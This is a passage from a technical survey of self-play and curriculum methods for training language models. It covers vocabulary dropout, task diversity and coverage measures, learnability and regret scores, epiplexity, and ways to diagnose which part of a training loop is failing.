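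### A collapse between the first two rounds

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tried to increase variety by restricting the proposer's vocabulary. The training program blocks a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, apart from those needed for formatting. It blocks a different set for each batch, so the proposer can't rely on one fixed template.

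They trained pairs of models for five rounds in a version of R-Zero that rewarded the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer, not the majority answer. Without blocking, most of the decline happened between the first two rounds:

| Measure, without blocking | 4B models, round 1 → 2 | 8B models, round 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Mean difficulty" | 0.50 → 0.86 | 0.71 → 0.92 |
| Proposer's answers that GPT-4.1-mini judged correct | 75.6% → 38.1% | 81.4% → 45.5% |

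Self-BLEU and novelty stayed flat for the whole run, so a team relying on them would have missed the change. Three other measures settled early: the Vendi score within each round, the randomness of the proposer's word choices, and epiplexity, which estimates how much learnable structure the tasks contain.

"Mean difficulty" is a confusing name because the measure appears to rise as problems become easier. Dineen and colleagues compare it with the 0.7 limit on solver accuracy, above which the filter rejects a problem as too easy. By the last round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's problems fell within the accepted range of 0.3 to 0.7.

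Easier problems can still have wrong answers. One proposer generated a problem about how many of 126 seeds were left after Sophie planted 34 on Saturday and 58 on Sunday. The proposer's answer was 92, but all ten of the solver's attempts gave the correct answer, 34.

Blocking tokens raised the Vendi score of the pooled problems. These figures are for blocking 25% of tokens:

| Models | Blocking | Round 1 | Rounds 1–5 pooled |
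|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | No | 44.6 | 52.1 |
| 4B | Yes | 61.5 | 70.2 |
| 8B | No | 40.0 | 42.2 |
| 8B | Yes | 51.1 | 57.2 |

Most of the difference in diversity between runs with and without blocking was already there in the first round. Dineen and colleagues report that diversity kept growing with blocking and leveled off without it. That fits the 8B models well, but for the 4B models the pooled score grew by 8.7 with blocking and 7.5 without it.

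The added variety came with less accurate answers. In the last round, about 32% of the proposer's answers were correct with blocking, compared with 38% without. The 8B solver still improved with blocking, from an average of 38.9% on six math benchmarks before training to 43.8% after. Without blocking, it averaged 39.4%. Much of the gain with blocking came from competition sets of 30 or 40 problems. On MATH-500, the score was 1.8 points lower with blocking than without.

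Blocking also improved scores in some subjects outside mathematics. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the 8B solver trained with blocking scored 10.1 points higher than the one trained without it. It also scored 5.0 points higher on medical questions, but 4.5 points lower on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

### Training a fresh model on the tasks

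A solver's final score depends on the proposer, the filter, the labels and five rounds of interaction between the models. To test the tasks more directly, Dineen and colleagues took the last-round problems from four 8B runs and had GPT-5-mini solve them. They kept only the problems where its answer matched the proposer's (20% to 31%), then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each of the four sets.

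| Source of the checked problems | Average on seven math benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 30.1% |
| Ordinary R-Zero | 38.2% |
| KL-Cov | 39.4% |
| Clip-Cov | 37.5% |
| Vocabulary blocking | 41.3% |

KL-Cov and Clip-Cov are existing methods for limiting updates that make a model's outputs more predictable. Vocabulary blocking gave the best result, 3.1 points above ordinary R-Zero. This result is stronger evidence of the problems' quality than the solver's score in the original run, because each fresh model started from the same weights and trained on answers that an outside model had confirmed.

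The size of the advantage is uncertain. The two models scored the same on MATH-500. The gap was equivalent to four problems on the AMC, a 40-problem set from American competitions, and to one problem on the 2025 AIME. Those five problems account for about three-fifths of the difference in the average. Most of the rest came from a 7.3-point gain on Minerva Math, a set of 272 science and math questions.

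The test also compares whole sets of tasks, which can differ in more than variety. Blocking had put more problems in the useful difficulty range, which could also have helped the fresh model. Each model trained for three passes over its own set, so a larger set would have meant more training.

### Results at other model sizes

Vocabulary blocking did not help every pair of models. The figures below are average scores on six math benchmarks.

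| Proposer and solver | No blocking | 15% blocked | 25% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B and 8B | 39.4% | 41.1% | 43.8% |
| 4B and 4B | 38.3% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| 8B and 4B | 38.8% | 37.4% | not reported |

In the run that paired an 8B proposer with a 4B solver, blocking applied only while the proposer wrote the final problems for each round. Neither version of R-Zero consistently improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a smaller model already trained to follow instructions. The model's score on MATH-500 was 47.7% before training, 47.3% after ordinary training and 47.4% after training with blocking.

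The 4B result is the clearest case of variety increasing while the model got worse. Blocking 25% of tokens raised the pooled Vendi score from 52.1 to 70.2 but lowered the solver's average by 1.8 points. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a small model has fewer ways to express an idea when its usual words are blocked.

They attribute the loss with the mixed pair to poorly matched difficulty, and point out that the 8B proposer's problems had trained a fresh 4B model well. But in that test, GPT-5-mini had filtered out most of the problems, including those whose stated answers differed from its own. So wrong answers could also explain why the results differed.

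### When less variety is better

A low diversity score may reflect useful focus. If a policy is good at algebra and weak at geometry, a week of geometry problems may teach it more than an even mix. Many training programs create this focus by choosing tasks according to how much the policy can learn from them.

Such a program can narrow even a fixed set of human-written tasks. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) scores each task by the variance of its rewards, S. For pass-or-fail tasks with solve rate p, this is the learnability score p(1−p). The method stores the highest-scoring tasks and samples from them with probability proportional to exp(κS), so a larger κ gives high-scoring tasks more weight. If κ were 20, a task with a 50% solve rate would be sampled about 25 times as often as one with a 90% solve rate.

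This sampling method sharply reduced the number of different tasks the policy saw, but it did no clear harm to held-out performance:

| Training | Math | Tool use | Machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 18.7% | 73.5% | 48.0% |
| Prioritized sampling only | 18.8% | 75.4% | 53.0% |
| Full method, with new task variations | 20.4% | 76.4% | 58.6% |

In the full method, the policy also created new starting points by revising its earlier answers and writing deliberately different ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that restoring diversity explains part of the gain. But the revisions also gave the policy practice at improving its own answers, which the final test measured, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. In the machine-learning tasks, scores after prioritized sampling also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 9.7 points).

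In one example, variety seems to have been necessary. A 7-billion-parameter model made no progress when it trained only on a machine-learning competition about requests for free pizza. When it trained on that competition and two others together, it learned the pizza task too.

### Coverage of a target domain

A team needs to specify the domain the policy is supposed to learn before it can distinguish useful focus from harmful narrowing. It can then measure how much of that domain the tasks cover. Mishra did this for competition mathematics by embedding about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set and dividing them into 128 clusters of similar problems. Mishra kept the clusters fixed and counted each generated problem toward the nearest one.

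| Proposer | Active clusters | Effective number of clusters | Share of problems in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 31 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 13 | 79.5% |
| Prism | 107 | 56 | 42.4% |

The effective number of clusters comes from the entropy of the cluster counts, much as in the Vendi score. R-Zero's problems fell into 65 clusters, but so unevenly that they were only as varied as problems spread evenly across 13. Training had made the proposer's problems less varied than the untrained model's.

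Mishra's own method, Prism, adds a coverage reward, which pays the proposer more for problems in rarely used clusters, as long as between 50% and 90% of the solver's answers agree. Prism's solver scored 2.6 points higher on average than R-Zero's across seven math benchmarks. The coverage reward doesn't account for all of that gain, because Prism also restarts the proposer from the latest solver in each round. On MATH-500, adding only the coverage reward raised the score by 0.9 points, or about four problems.

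As Mishra increased the weight of the coverage reward from 1 to 3 and 5, the MATH-500 score rose from 78.3% to 79.8% and 81.0%. At a weight of 8, it fell to 78.8%. The drop fits the explanation that the proposer began to favor obscure clusters over useful problems, but it amounts to about 11 of 500 problems and could be chance.

These cluster counts include off-topic and meaningless problems, because every problem has a nearest cluster. They also don't distinguish a hundred copies of one problem from a hundred different problems in the same cluster. Mishra also notes that Prism's reward and evaluation used the same embeddings, and that a different embedding model would provide a better check.

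Equal coverage isn't always the right goal. Suppose the intended use is 40% algebra, 30% geometry, 20% probability and 10% number theory. A training set with this mix has an effective number of 3.6 topics, while one with 25% of each has 4. The even set is more diverse, but 20% of its tasks would have to move to other topics to match the intended use. A team may have good reason to depart from the intended mix, for example if the policy has already mastered algebra. Measuring the gap lets the team check whether it is deliberate and state the reason for it.

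### Variety among valid tasks

Defective tasks can make a collection look more varied because they don't resemble anything else in it. The two identical pairs had a Vendi score of 2. Adding two nonsense tasks, unrelated to the pairs and to each other, raises the score to about 3.8, although there are still only two useful kinds of task.

The problem about the mayor and the houses may be a real example. In the full version, the mayor gives each of 20 houses a "unique color" from a palette of ten, which is impossible if no two houses can share a color. Comparing solution programs would probably not expose the mistake, because Li and colleagues instructed their code model to infer the most likely meaning of a flawed problem and write a program for that meaning.

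A better approach is to measure variety only among valid tasks. Dineen and colleagues did this for problems from the last round that fell in the accepted difficulty range, using GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether each problem was well-posed and its stated answer was correct.

| | 4B, no blocking | 4B, blocking | 8B, no blocking | 8B, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the difficulty range | 946 | 1,222 | 510 | 1,408 |
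| Well-posed | 850 (90%) | 925 (76%) | 465 (91%) | 1,112 (79%) |
| Correct stated answer | 275 | 269 | 163 | 325 |

Blocking more than doubled the share of ill-posed problems, so some of the variety it appeared to add may have come from defects. Its advantage in Vendi score was about 15 across all generated problems, but only 11.4 with the 4B models and 7.5 with the 8B models among well-posed problems. Among problems with correct answers, the advantage was 7.1 and 2.8, respectively.

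The 4B result is more convincing than the 8B result because blocking barely changed the number of correct problems. With the 8B models, blocking doubled that number, and a larger sample can have a higher Vendi score simply because it has more chances to include rare kinds of task. Drawing samples of equal size would remove this effect. The number of valid tasks still needs reporting alongside the score, because ten different correct problems could outscore a thousand that cover nine topics.

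## Can the model still learn from the tasks it is given?

A set of tasks can be valid and varied and still teach the policy nothing, because the policy already solves them all or can't solve any of them. The average solve rate doesn't reveal this. Suppose three pools of tasks all have an average solve rate of 50%, the verifier makes no mistakes, and the policy attempts each task eight times:

| Pool | Solve rates | Average learnability score | Groups that carry a gradient |
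|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every task at 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| B | Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.17 | 78% |
| C | Half the tasks at 0%, half at 100% | 0 | 0% |

Pool A is close to ideal for training, while pool C is useless. To know whether its tasks are informative, a team therefore needs to look at the whole distribution of solve rates.

The learnability score, p(1−p), is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. The reward is either 0 or 1, so squaring it changes nothing, and the reward and its square both average p. Variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which gives p − p², or p(1−p). Averaging over a pool with mean solve rate m gives

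average learnability = m(1−m) − variance of the solve rates across tasks

All three pools have m(1−m) = 0.25. In pool C the solve rates vary as much as possible, so the second term is also 0.25 and subtracting it leaves zero.

### The chance that a group carries a gradient

A group of G attempts carries no gradient if all of them pass, which has probability p^G, or if all of them fail, which has probability (1−p)^G. If the attempts are independent, then

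chance of a gradient = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Solve rate | Learnability score | Chance with 8 attempts | Chance with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 57% | 81% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 34% | 56% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 8% | 15% |

Larger groups let the model learn from some of the hard tasks, but they require more computation. At a 1% solve rate, doubling the group from eight attempts to 16 roughly doubles both the chance of a gradient and the computation needed, so the policy gets no more groups with a gradient for the same computation. At 50%, the extra eight attempts add almost no new groups with a gradient, although they do make each comparison less noisy.

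As tasks become very easy or very hard, the learnability score falls faster than the chance that a group produces a gradient. At a solve rate of 90%, the score is 36% of its maximum, but 57% of groups of eight still produce a gradient. Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the squared advantages in any group that produces a gradient add up to the group size, G, regardless of the solve rate. The chance of a gradient is therefore a better guide than the learnability score to how many tasks will affect a standard GRPO update.

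### Estimating a solve rate from a few attempts

Eight attempts are enough for an update but give a poor estimate of the solve rate p. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and about 29% of the time it will be at most 25% or at least 75%. If the model fails all eight attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, the 95% upper confidence bound. After 64 failures in 64 attempts, that bound is still 4.6%.

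The estimated learnability score is also too low on average. With n attempts, the average estimate is (n−1)/n of the true value, so multiplying by 8/7 corrects it for groups of eight. Keeping the tasks with the highest estimated scores causes a different error, because it favors tasks that scored high by luck. A team needs new attempts at the chosen tasks to measure how informative they are.

The same uncertainty affects the 147 problems that Zhu and Han classified as never solved, since eight new attempts at each, without hints, solved 2.2% of them. If the problems were equally hard, each attempt would have about a 0.3% chance of success, and a group of eight attempts would produce a gradient about once in every 45 visits to a problem. On the other visits, the results would look the same as those from an impossible problem.

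### Tasks that become useful later

Some never-solved tasks become informative as the policy improves. Zhu and Han retested the same 147 problems throughout a 1,200-step GRPO run. The share solved within eight attempts rose to about 24% by step 300 to 400 and then stopped rising. More than 75% of the problems were still unsolved at the end of the run.

The SWE-Gym audit found that most never-solved tasks had faulty tests, but most of these 147 math problems were sound. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, reached the expected answer on 136 of them. A zero solve rate therefore doesn't show whether a task is broken or just hard.

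The sound tasks were also worth keeping, provided the policy received hints during training. The model trained with Zhu and Han's hint-based method outscored one trained with ordinary GRPO across nine benchmarks. It also did better on 22 other problems that the untrained model had never solved in the original screening. When tested without hints, it succeeded in 31.8% of attempts, compared with 23.9% for the GRPO model. That gap is equivalent to fewer than two problems, and the hints brought in knowledge from a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that hard problems are more informative on their own.

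### Regret and the origins of the learnability score

The learnability score comes from earlier research on agents in mazes and other small simulated worlds. Researchers wanted a program to generate levels that would improve the agent, but rewarding the program whenever the agent failed often led to impossible levels.

Regret offered a way around this. It is the difference between the best score that any policy could achieve on a level and the score of the current policy:

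regret = best achievable return − current policy's return

Regret is zero on an impossible level, where even the best policy fails, and on a level the learner has mastered. Dennis and colleagues built a method called PAIRED on this idea in 2020. It trains a second agent and estimates regret from the gap between the two agents' scores. In theory, if the level generator and the learner both reach their best strategies, the learner's largest regret on any level is as small as possible.

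The best achievable return is usually unknown, so later methods approximate regret. Prioritized Level Replay runs the agent on random levels, stores those with high scores, and returns to them during training. One version scores a level by the best return seen so far minus the return the agent predicted. Another, called positive value loss, averages how far outcomes exceeded the agent's predictions. Both scores depend on how well the agent predicts its own returns.

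*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these approximations of regret picked useful levels. It compared the scores of 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across ten ranges of solve rate, with each level's solve rate and learnability. The score based on the best return had no correlation with learnability and rose slightly with the solve rate. It should have fallen, because regret on solvable pass-or-fail levels is roughly 1 − p, where p is the solve rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also selected levels the agent had already mastered.

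The paper's abstract states that the approximations correlate with success rate instead of regret, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The results do show that neither score reliably identified levels that the agent solved only some of the time. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions were poor because it could see only a small part of its surroundings.

Their replacement measures the solve rate, p, directly. It tries the current policy on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1−p), and by default repeats this after every 50 updates. They justify the formula as the chance of a successful experience, p, multiplied by the room left for improvement, 1 − p. The resulting agents did better than those trained with the earlier methods when each agent was tested on the levels where it did worst, but the methods had similar average success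 across all levels of the single-robot task.

Regret itself performed well when the researchers could calculate it. Ranking only the solvable levels by 1 − p matched the new method, but ranking all levels this way performed poorly because it selected impossible ones. The learnability score avoids this problem because it is zero when p is zero, but it is also zero for hard levels that the agent has yet to solve.

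### Work since *No Regrets*

Researchers haven't settled on one score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses p(1−p) to choose generated game worlds and cites the 2024 results as the reason. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) restates the score as the variance of returns, which also applies when rewards aren't simply pass or fail.

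Other researchers are still trying to estimate regret more accurately. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new approximation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, so it proposes another. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses positive value loss.

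For language models, aiming at a 50% solve rate hasn't always helped. Chae and colleagues changed the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero so that it was highest when the solver succeeded half the time, and final validation accuracy was 2% lower than with the original reward. They tested only one system, with small models, but their result is a warning against treating p(1−p) as a measure of how much a model will learn. According to Zhu and Han, Foster and colleagues (2025) proved that this quantity, the variance of success, limits how much the policy can be expected to improve. A high value therefore allows a large improvement but doesn't guarantee one.

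### Structure that a limited learner can extract

Epiplexity is an attempt to measure the learnable content of data without choosing a test for the trained model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define it by asking how a learner with limited computation could describe a dataset most briefly. The description has two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the extra information needed to correct the program's predictions. With both lengths in bits, the learner looks for the program P that minimizes

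length of P + average of log₂(1 / probability that P gives the data)

Epiplexity is the length of the best program for predicting the data that a learner with limited computing time can run. Time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that learner. A page of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than one that treats every digit as equally likely. The same digit repeated a million times also has very little, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to capture.

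Epiplexity can be roughly estimated as the area between a model's loss curve and its final loss. The loss curve shows how badly the model predicts each new piece of data during training. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. A large area means that the model kept learning structure for a long time.

Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with rows of 64 cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule. A model was given the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 changes. It quickly mastered one rule, made no progress on another, and improved steadily on a third. Only the third rule produced high epiplexity. The second rule is just as simple and involves no chance, but the model didn't have enough computation to predict its results. A stronger policy can therefore learn from a task that looks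 random to a weaker one.

The loss-curve estimate takes little extra work if a team has already trained a model on the data, but it relies on an approximation that Finzi and colleagues can't fully justify. Their more rigorous method usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The two methods ranked datasets in broadly similar order, although the loss-curve estimates were typically several times larger. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, whether or not that structure is useful for a particular task.

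### Epiplexity of self-written tasks

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the loss-curve method to coding tasks like those in Absolute Zero. They argue that a model can keep improving from its own tasks only if the learnable information in those tasks increases from round to round. When they measured this information (epiplexity) during self-play, it fluctuated widely instead.

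Tasks whose answer was a program had much higher epiplexity than tasks whose answer was an input or an output. The model may learn more from writing programs, but Absolute Zero also doesn't check the descriptions of these tasks, so some of them may be ill-posed. Epiplexity can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures how predictable the data become, not whether they are correct.

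The estimate also depends on the measuring model. As Liu and colleagues used larger models, the estimate rose and then fell, which they attribute to the largest models memorizing the data. Comparisons between rounds therefore need the same measuring model and training budget. The estimate also comes from training that model to predict text, whereas a reinforcement learning policy learns from rewards. Liu and colleagues describe their experiments as small diagnostics, note that few studies have validated epiplexity, and recommend using it alongside task accuracy.

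### More solvable tasks, fewer theorems proved

A system can produce more tasks at a useful difficulty and still learn less from them. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen et al., 2026) reports this result from a theorem-proving experiment. Wrong labels can't explain it, because the solver wrote its proofs in Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step.

The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed theorems. In each round, the solver attempted every theorem eight times. For each one it hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem for practice. A third model, the Guide, rated how relevant the practice theorem was and how cleanly the proposer had stated it. The proposer's reward was

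(1 − s) × Guide's rating

where s is the solver's solve rate on the practice theorem. The first factor became zero if the solver never succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch.

Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide's rating from the reward. Without it, the proposer wrote far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. Over 80% of the practice theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions grew to almost ten times the targets' average length. The theorems had suitable solve rates, but they were difficult mainly because they were convoluted.

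The Guide's benefit was modest. Based on fitted curves, the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This gap is 1.6 points, and the researchers treat differences below 1.1 points with caution. The version with the Guide led throughout training. Both versions did much better than reinforcement learning on the targets alone, so even the convoluted theorems had some value.

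Basing each practice theorem on an unproved target mattered more. When the researchers removed this link as well as the Guide, the proposer still wrote many difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than it did without practice theorems. Neither p(1−p) nor the count of gradient-carrying groups would have shown the difference, because neither is calculated using the targets.

The Guide also depended on human judgment. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the theorems it produced, and revised the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they saw. A different proposer might produce theorems with faults that those instructions don't cover. The Guide didn't learn during the run, and Bailey and colleagues expect that harder targets would require a Guide that does.

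Two other variants show how a stream of tasks can stop being informative. When the proposer was never trained, the supply of useful practice theorems shrank as the solver mastered the kinds the proposer could write. When the solver was trained with a different method, called CISPO, its outputs became almost identical from one attempt to the next. Its solve rates then clustered at 0% and 100%, as in pool C, and the proposer received almost no reward. A lack of mixed groups can therefore result from a change in the solver rather than from poor tasks.

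### Three tasks with perfect learnability scores

Tasks that score well but aren't worth training on are easy to construct. In each case below, the verifier accepts half of the untrained policy's attempts, so the learnability score is at its maximum of 0.25 and 99% of groups of eight attempts produce a gradient.

In the coin-flip task, the policy must guess the result of a fair coin, which the program flips again for every attempt, so no policy can average better than 50%. Updates reinforce whichever guess happened to be right, and over many groups these effects cancel out, apart from side effects such as the clipping bias seen with random rewards.

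True regret is zero here, since the best possible policy also scores 50%. But an estimate that subtracts the average return from the best return seen so far would stay at 0.5 after one lucky success. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem "regret stagnation", which also occurs when the policy can't observe information it would need to do better.

The mislabeled task asks how many posts a straight 60-meter fence has if there is one every 5 meters, including one at each end. The correct answer is 13, but the label is 12, and the policy gives each answer half the time. Training pushes the policy toward 12, so the solve rate measured by the verifier rises from 50% to 100% while the true solve rate falls to zero. Flawed tasks supplied about a fifth of the gradient-carrying groups in SWE-Gym, so this problem isn't rare.

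The third case is a thousand copies of one good task. Each copy has a score of 0.25, so adding up the scores makes the collection look a thousand times as informative as the single task. After the policy trains on a few copies, its solve rate rises on all of them, and it learns little from the rest.

| Task | Epiplexity | Solve rate after training | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Near zero for the results of the flips | Stays near 50% | Repeated measurement after training |
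| Wrong label | Can be high if many labels share a complex error | Rises according to the verifier, falls in truth | An independent check of the answer |
| A thousand copies | Little more than for one copy | Rises on all copies together | A diversity measure, or new solve rates after a few updates |

Epiplexity identifies the coin flips and the copies, but it does not detect wrong labels. A consistent mistake is a pattern that a model can learn just as it learns a correct rule. A team therefore has to check validity before using any of these scores as evidence that a task is useful.

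### Measuring learning progress directly

Learning progress is the change in the policy's performance after it trains on the tasks. It shows more directly than p(1−p) whether the policy can learn from them, because p(1−p) measures only how much the policy's results vary. Rutherford and colleagues trace learning progress to research from 2007 onward that chose tasks by how much the agent was improving.

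Progress on a single task is too noisy to measure with only a few attempts. Suppose a policy attempts each of 1,000 tasks eight times before training and eight times after, and its true success rate on every task stays at 50%. About 38 of the tasks will appear to improve by at least 50 percentage points through luck alone, and a curriculum that favored the largest improvements would select these tasks. Reliably detecting a real rise from 50% to 60% on one task takes nearly 400 attempts before training and nearly 400 after.

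Measuring progress on a fixed group of tasks takes much less compute because the errors average out. Zhu and Han retested their 147 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of 1,176 attempts per checkpoint, not many more than the 1,024 in a single training step. Measuring this way every 100 steps would add only about 1% to the number of attempts a team generates.

Bailey and colleagues report the share of theorems proved at least once at any point in the run, which can rise even if the solver never improves. A solver with a fixed 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt would have about an 80% chance of proving it at least once in 1,600 attempts (eight attempts in each of 200 rounds). They therefore compared their method with repeated sampling from an unchanged model, and also checked that the share proved within eight attempts rose during training.

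Neither count shows which training tasks caused the progress. To find out, a team can copy the current policy, train one copy with the tasks in question and another with replacements, and test both on the same independent problems. Each comparison requires at least two training runs, and more if the team repeats it with different random seeds. Dineen and colleagues' test with fresh models takes less compute than rerunning a whole self-play system, but a fresh model may learn from tasks that the current policy has already mastered.

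Short comparisons can miss failures that develop slowly. In the theorem-proving experiment, the proposer without the Guide began to write many more solvable but convoluted theorems only after about 4 million generated outputs. Bailey and colleagues' main run produced over 6 billion tokens, and every variant they compared needed its own long run.

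## How can a team tell which part of the training loop is failing?

The most direct way to find a fault is to rerun the whole system with one part changed, but each rerun can take as much compute as the original training. A team can often narrow the search first by giving old tasks to new policies or rescoring old attempts with a different verifier. This works only if the team saved the necessary records during the run.

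### What to save during a run

A task snapshot holds the prompt, the starting files, the label or hidden tests, and how often the curriculum drew the task. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen set of generated environments, along with the generator's prompts and the validation scripts, so that others can check claims about quality.

The team also needs the exact version of the verifier and the environment at each step. For a model judge, that includes the judge's prompt. For an agent, it includes the available tools, the limit on actions, the reset procedure and the sampling settings, because changing any of these can change the score. A team can easily lose such a setting. The checkpoints for Bora's robot, for example, left out the curriculum level.

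A team that discards all its rejected tasks can't tell whether a shortage of new tasks came from a worse proposer or a stricter filter. Keeping a random sample of them is enough if the team runs every check on each sampled task.

Raw rollouts contain the policy's full output and everything the environment returned, so a team can rescore them with a new verifier, which it can't do with only a reward chart. A team that runs 25,000 attempts per step may have to save only a sample, and it should then record how it chose the sample. Policy checkpoints are just as necessary, because saved rollouts show only how the policy handled the tasks it received at the time, while the team can run a checkpoint on any task.

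### Cross-scoring

Cross-scoring means running an old and a new policy, each on both the old and new tasks, then scoring all the attempts with the old verifier, the new verifier and an independent one. This gives four sets of attempts and 12 scores. The training run has already produced two of the four sets (the old policy on old tasks and the new policy on new tasks), so the team has to generate only the other two.

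In the earlier example, the reward rose from 0.50 to 0.82 although the policy's weights never changed. Cross-scoring would give these results:

| Tasks | Old verifier | New verifier | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 50% easy | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| New mix, 90% easy | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The old and new policies produce the same table, apart from sampling noise, which rules out the policy as the cause. Every verifier gives higher scores in the second row than in the first, so the new tasks are easier for this policy. The new verifier scores both rows higher than the independent check does, so it has become too lenient.

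As before, how much each cause contributes to the rise depends on which changed first. The tasks account for 0.24 and the verifier for 0.08 in one order, and for 0.17 and 0.15 in the other.

One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each component's contribution over every possible order of changing the components. It assigns about 0.20 of the rise to the tasks and 0.11 to the verifier. With four components (policy, tasks, verifier and environment), there are 24 orders to average.

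An average can hide the most important fact when two components interact strongly. Suppose a new verifier accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and the policy has learned to give that answer half the time. The old policy gave it in only 2% of attempts. The tasks stay the same, and the old verifier makes no mistakes:

| | Old verifier | New verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| New policy | 0.40 | 0.90 |

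Changing the policy lowers the score by 0.10 if it happens before the verifier changes and raises it by 0.38 if it happens after. The average is a gain of 0.14, which looks like modest progress even though the new policy is less accurate than the old one. A team should therefore report the whole table, not only the shares of credit.

Published studies usually fill in only part of such a grid. In their test of Absolute Zero's tasks, Chae and colleagues varied the tasks and the policy (the trained model and its untrained starting point) but always used the interpreter as the verifier.

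Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, varied the tasks and held everything else constant. Their system trains a single model to write questions about long documents, answer them, and judge the answers. They took questions from successive stages of training and had an outside model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, answer them while a second outside model graded the answers. Qwen failed more often on questions from later stages.

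The solver and grader stayed the same, so the questions must have changed. They may have become harder, as the researchers conclude, but wrong reference answers would also make an outside model fail more often. Independently checking the reference answers would distinguish between these explanations.

### Freezing one component at a time

Cross-scoring describes what changed between two points in a run. To find out whether a component's updates caused a problem, a team can train again with that component frozen and compare the result with a normal run.

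| Frozen component | What the experiment can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Whether updating the task writer helps or harms the solver | Whether difficulty, variety or answer accuracy made the difference |
| Solver | Whether the tasks drift even when the solver stays the same | How the tasks would respond to an improving solver |
| Verifier | Whether updating the verifier changes the outcome | Whether the frozen verifier is accurate |
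| Environment | Whether software changes during the run moved the scores | Faults that were there from the start |

The team can sometimes restart from a checkpoint instead of from the beginning. If reward and external scores diverge at step 300, it can go back to a checkpoint at step 250 and run several short branches, each with one component frozen. It also needs two or more branches with nothing frozen and different random seeds, to see how much the results vary by chance.

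*SPELL* reports an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are averages over four groups of tests on long documents.

| Version | Average score | Change from full system |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2 | −9.0 |
| Full system | 47.2 | – |
| No updates to the question writer | 42.6 | −4.6 |
| No updates to the verifier | 46.8 | −0.4 |
| Verifier updated without the step that ties its votes to a string check | 45.7 | −1.5 |
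| No verifier, only the string check | 44.0 | −3.2 |

Freezing the question writer lowered scores the most. About two-thirds of the drop came from one group of tests that require combining facts from several documents, where the score fell by 12.2 points. The score on financial reports fell by only 0.3 points. The outside model's failure rate also stopped rising, which is consistent with the solver running out of suitably hard questions.

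Updating the verifier made little difference, and updating it carelessly gave a lower score than leaving it alone. Removing it altogether lowered the score by 3.2 points, however, so the 0.4-point loss doesn't mean the verifier is unimportant. The effect of removing it also depends on the rest of the system. When the researchers replaced the string check with a strong outside judge, removing the verifier lowered the score by only 0.5 points.

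These results have two weaknesses. Each score averages eight evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. The three roles also share one set of weights, so training the other roles can still change the behavior of a role whose own updates are turned off.

*Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) avoids the second problem by using separate models for the proposer and solver in PasoDoble, a math system. Freezing the proposer lowered the solver's average score by 1.1 to 4.4 points in all six models tested. The largest model, Qwen3-4B, scored 41.5% at the start of reinforcement learning, 46.8% after training with a frozen proposer, and 51.2% with an updated one. Updating the proposer accounted for a little under half of that gain.

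The paper's explanation is that a frozen proposer's questions stop getting harder and more varied. A trained proposer may instead help because it supplies more accurate labels. In a related run with Qwen3-1.7B in the same paper, the share of the proposer's answers that matched GPT-5 Mini's rose from 50% at the start to 58.7% at step 200. The freezing experiment can't separate the two explanations.

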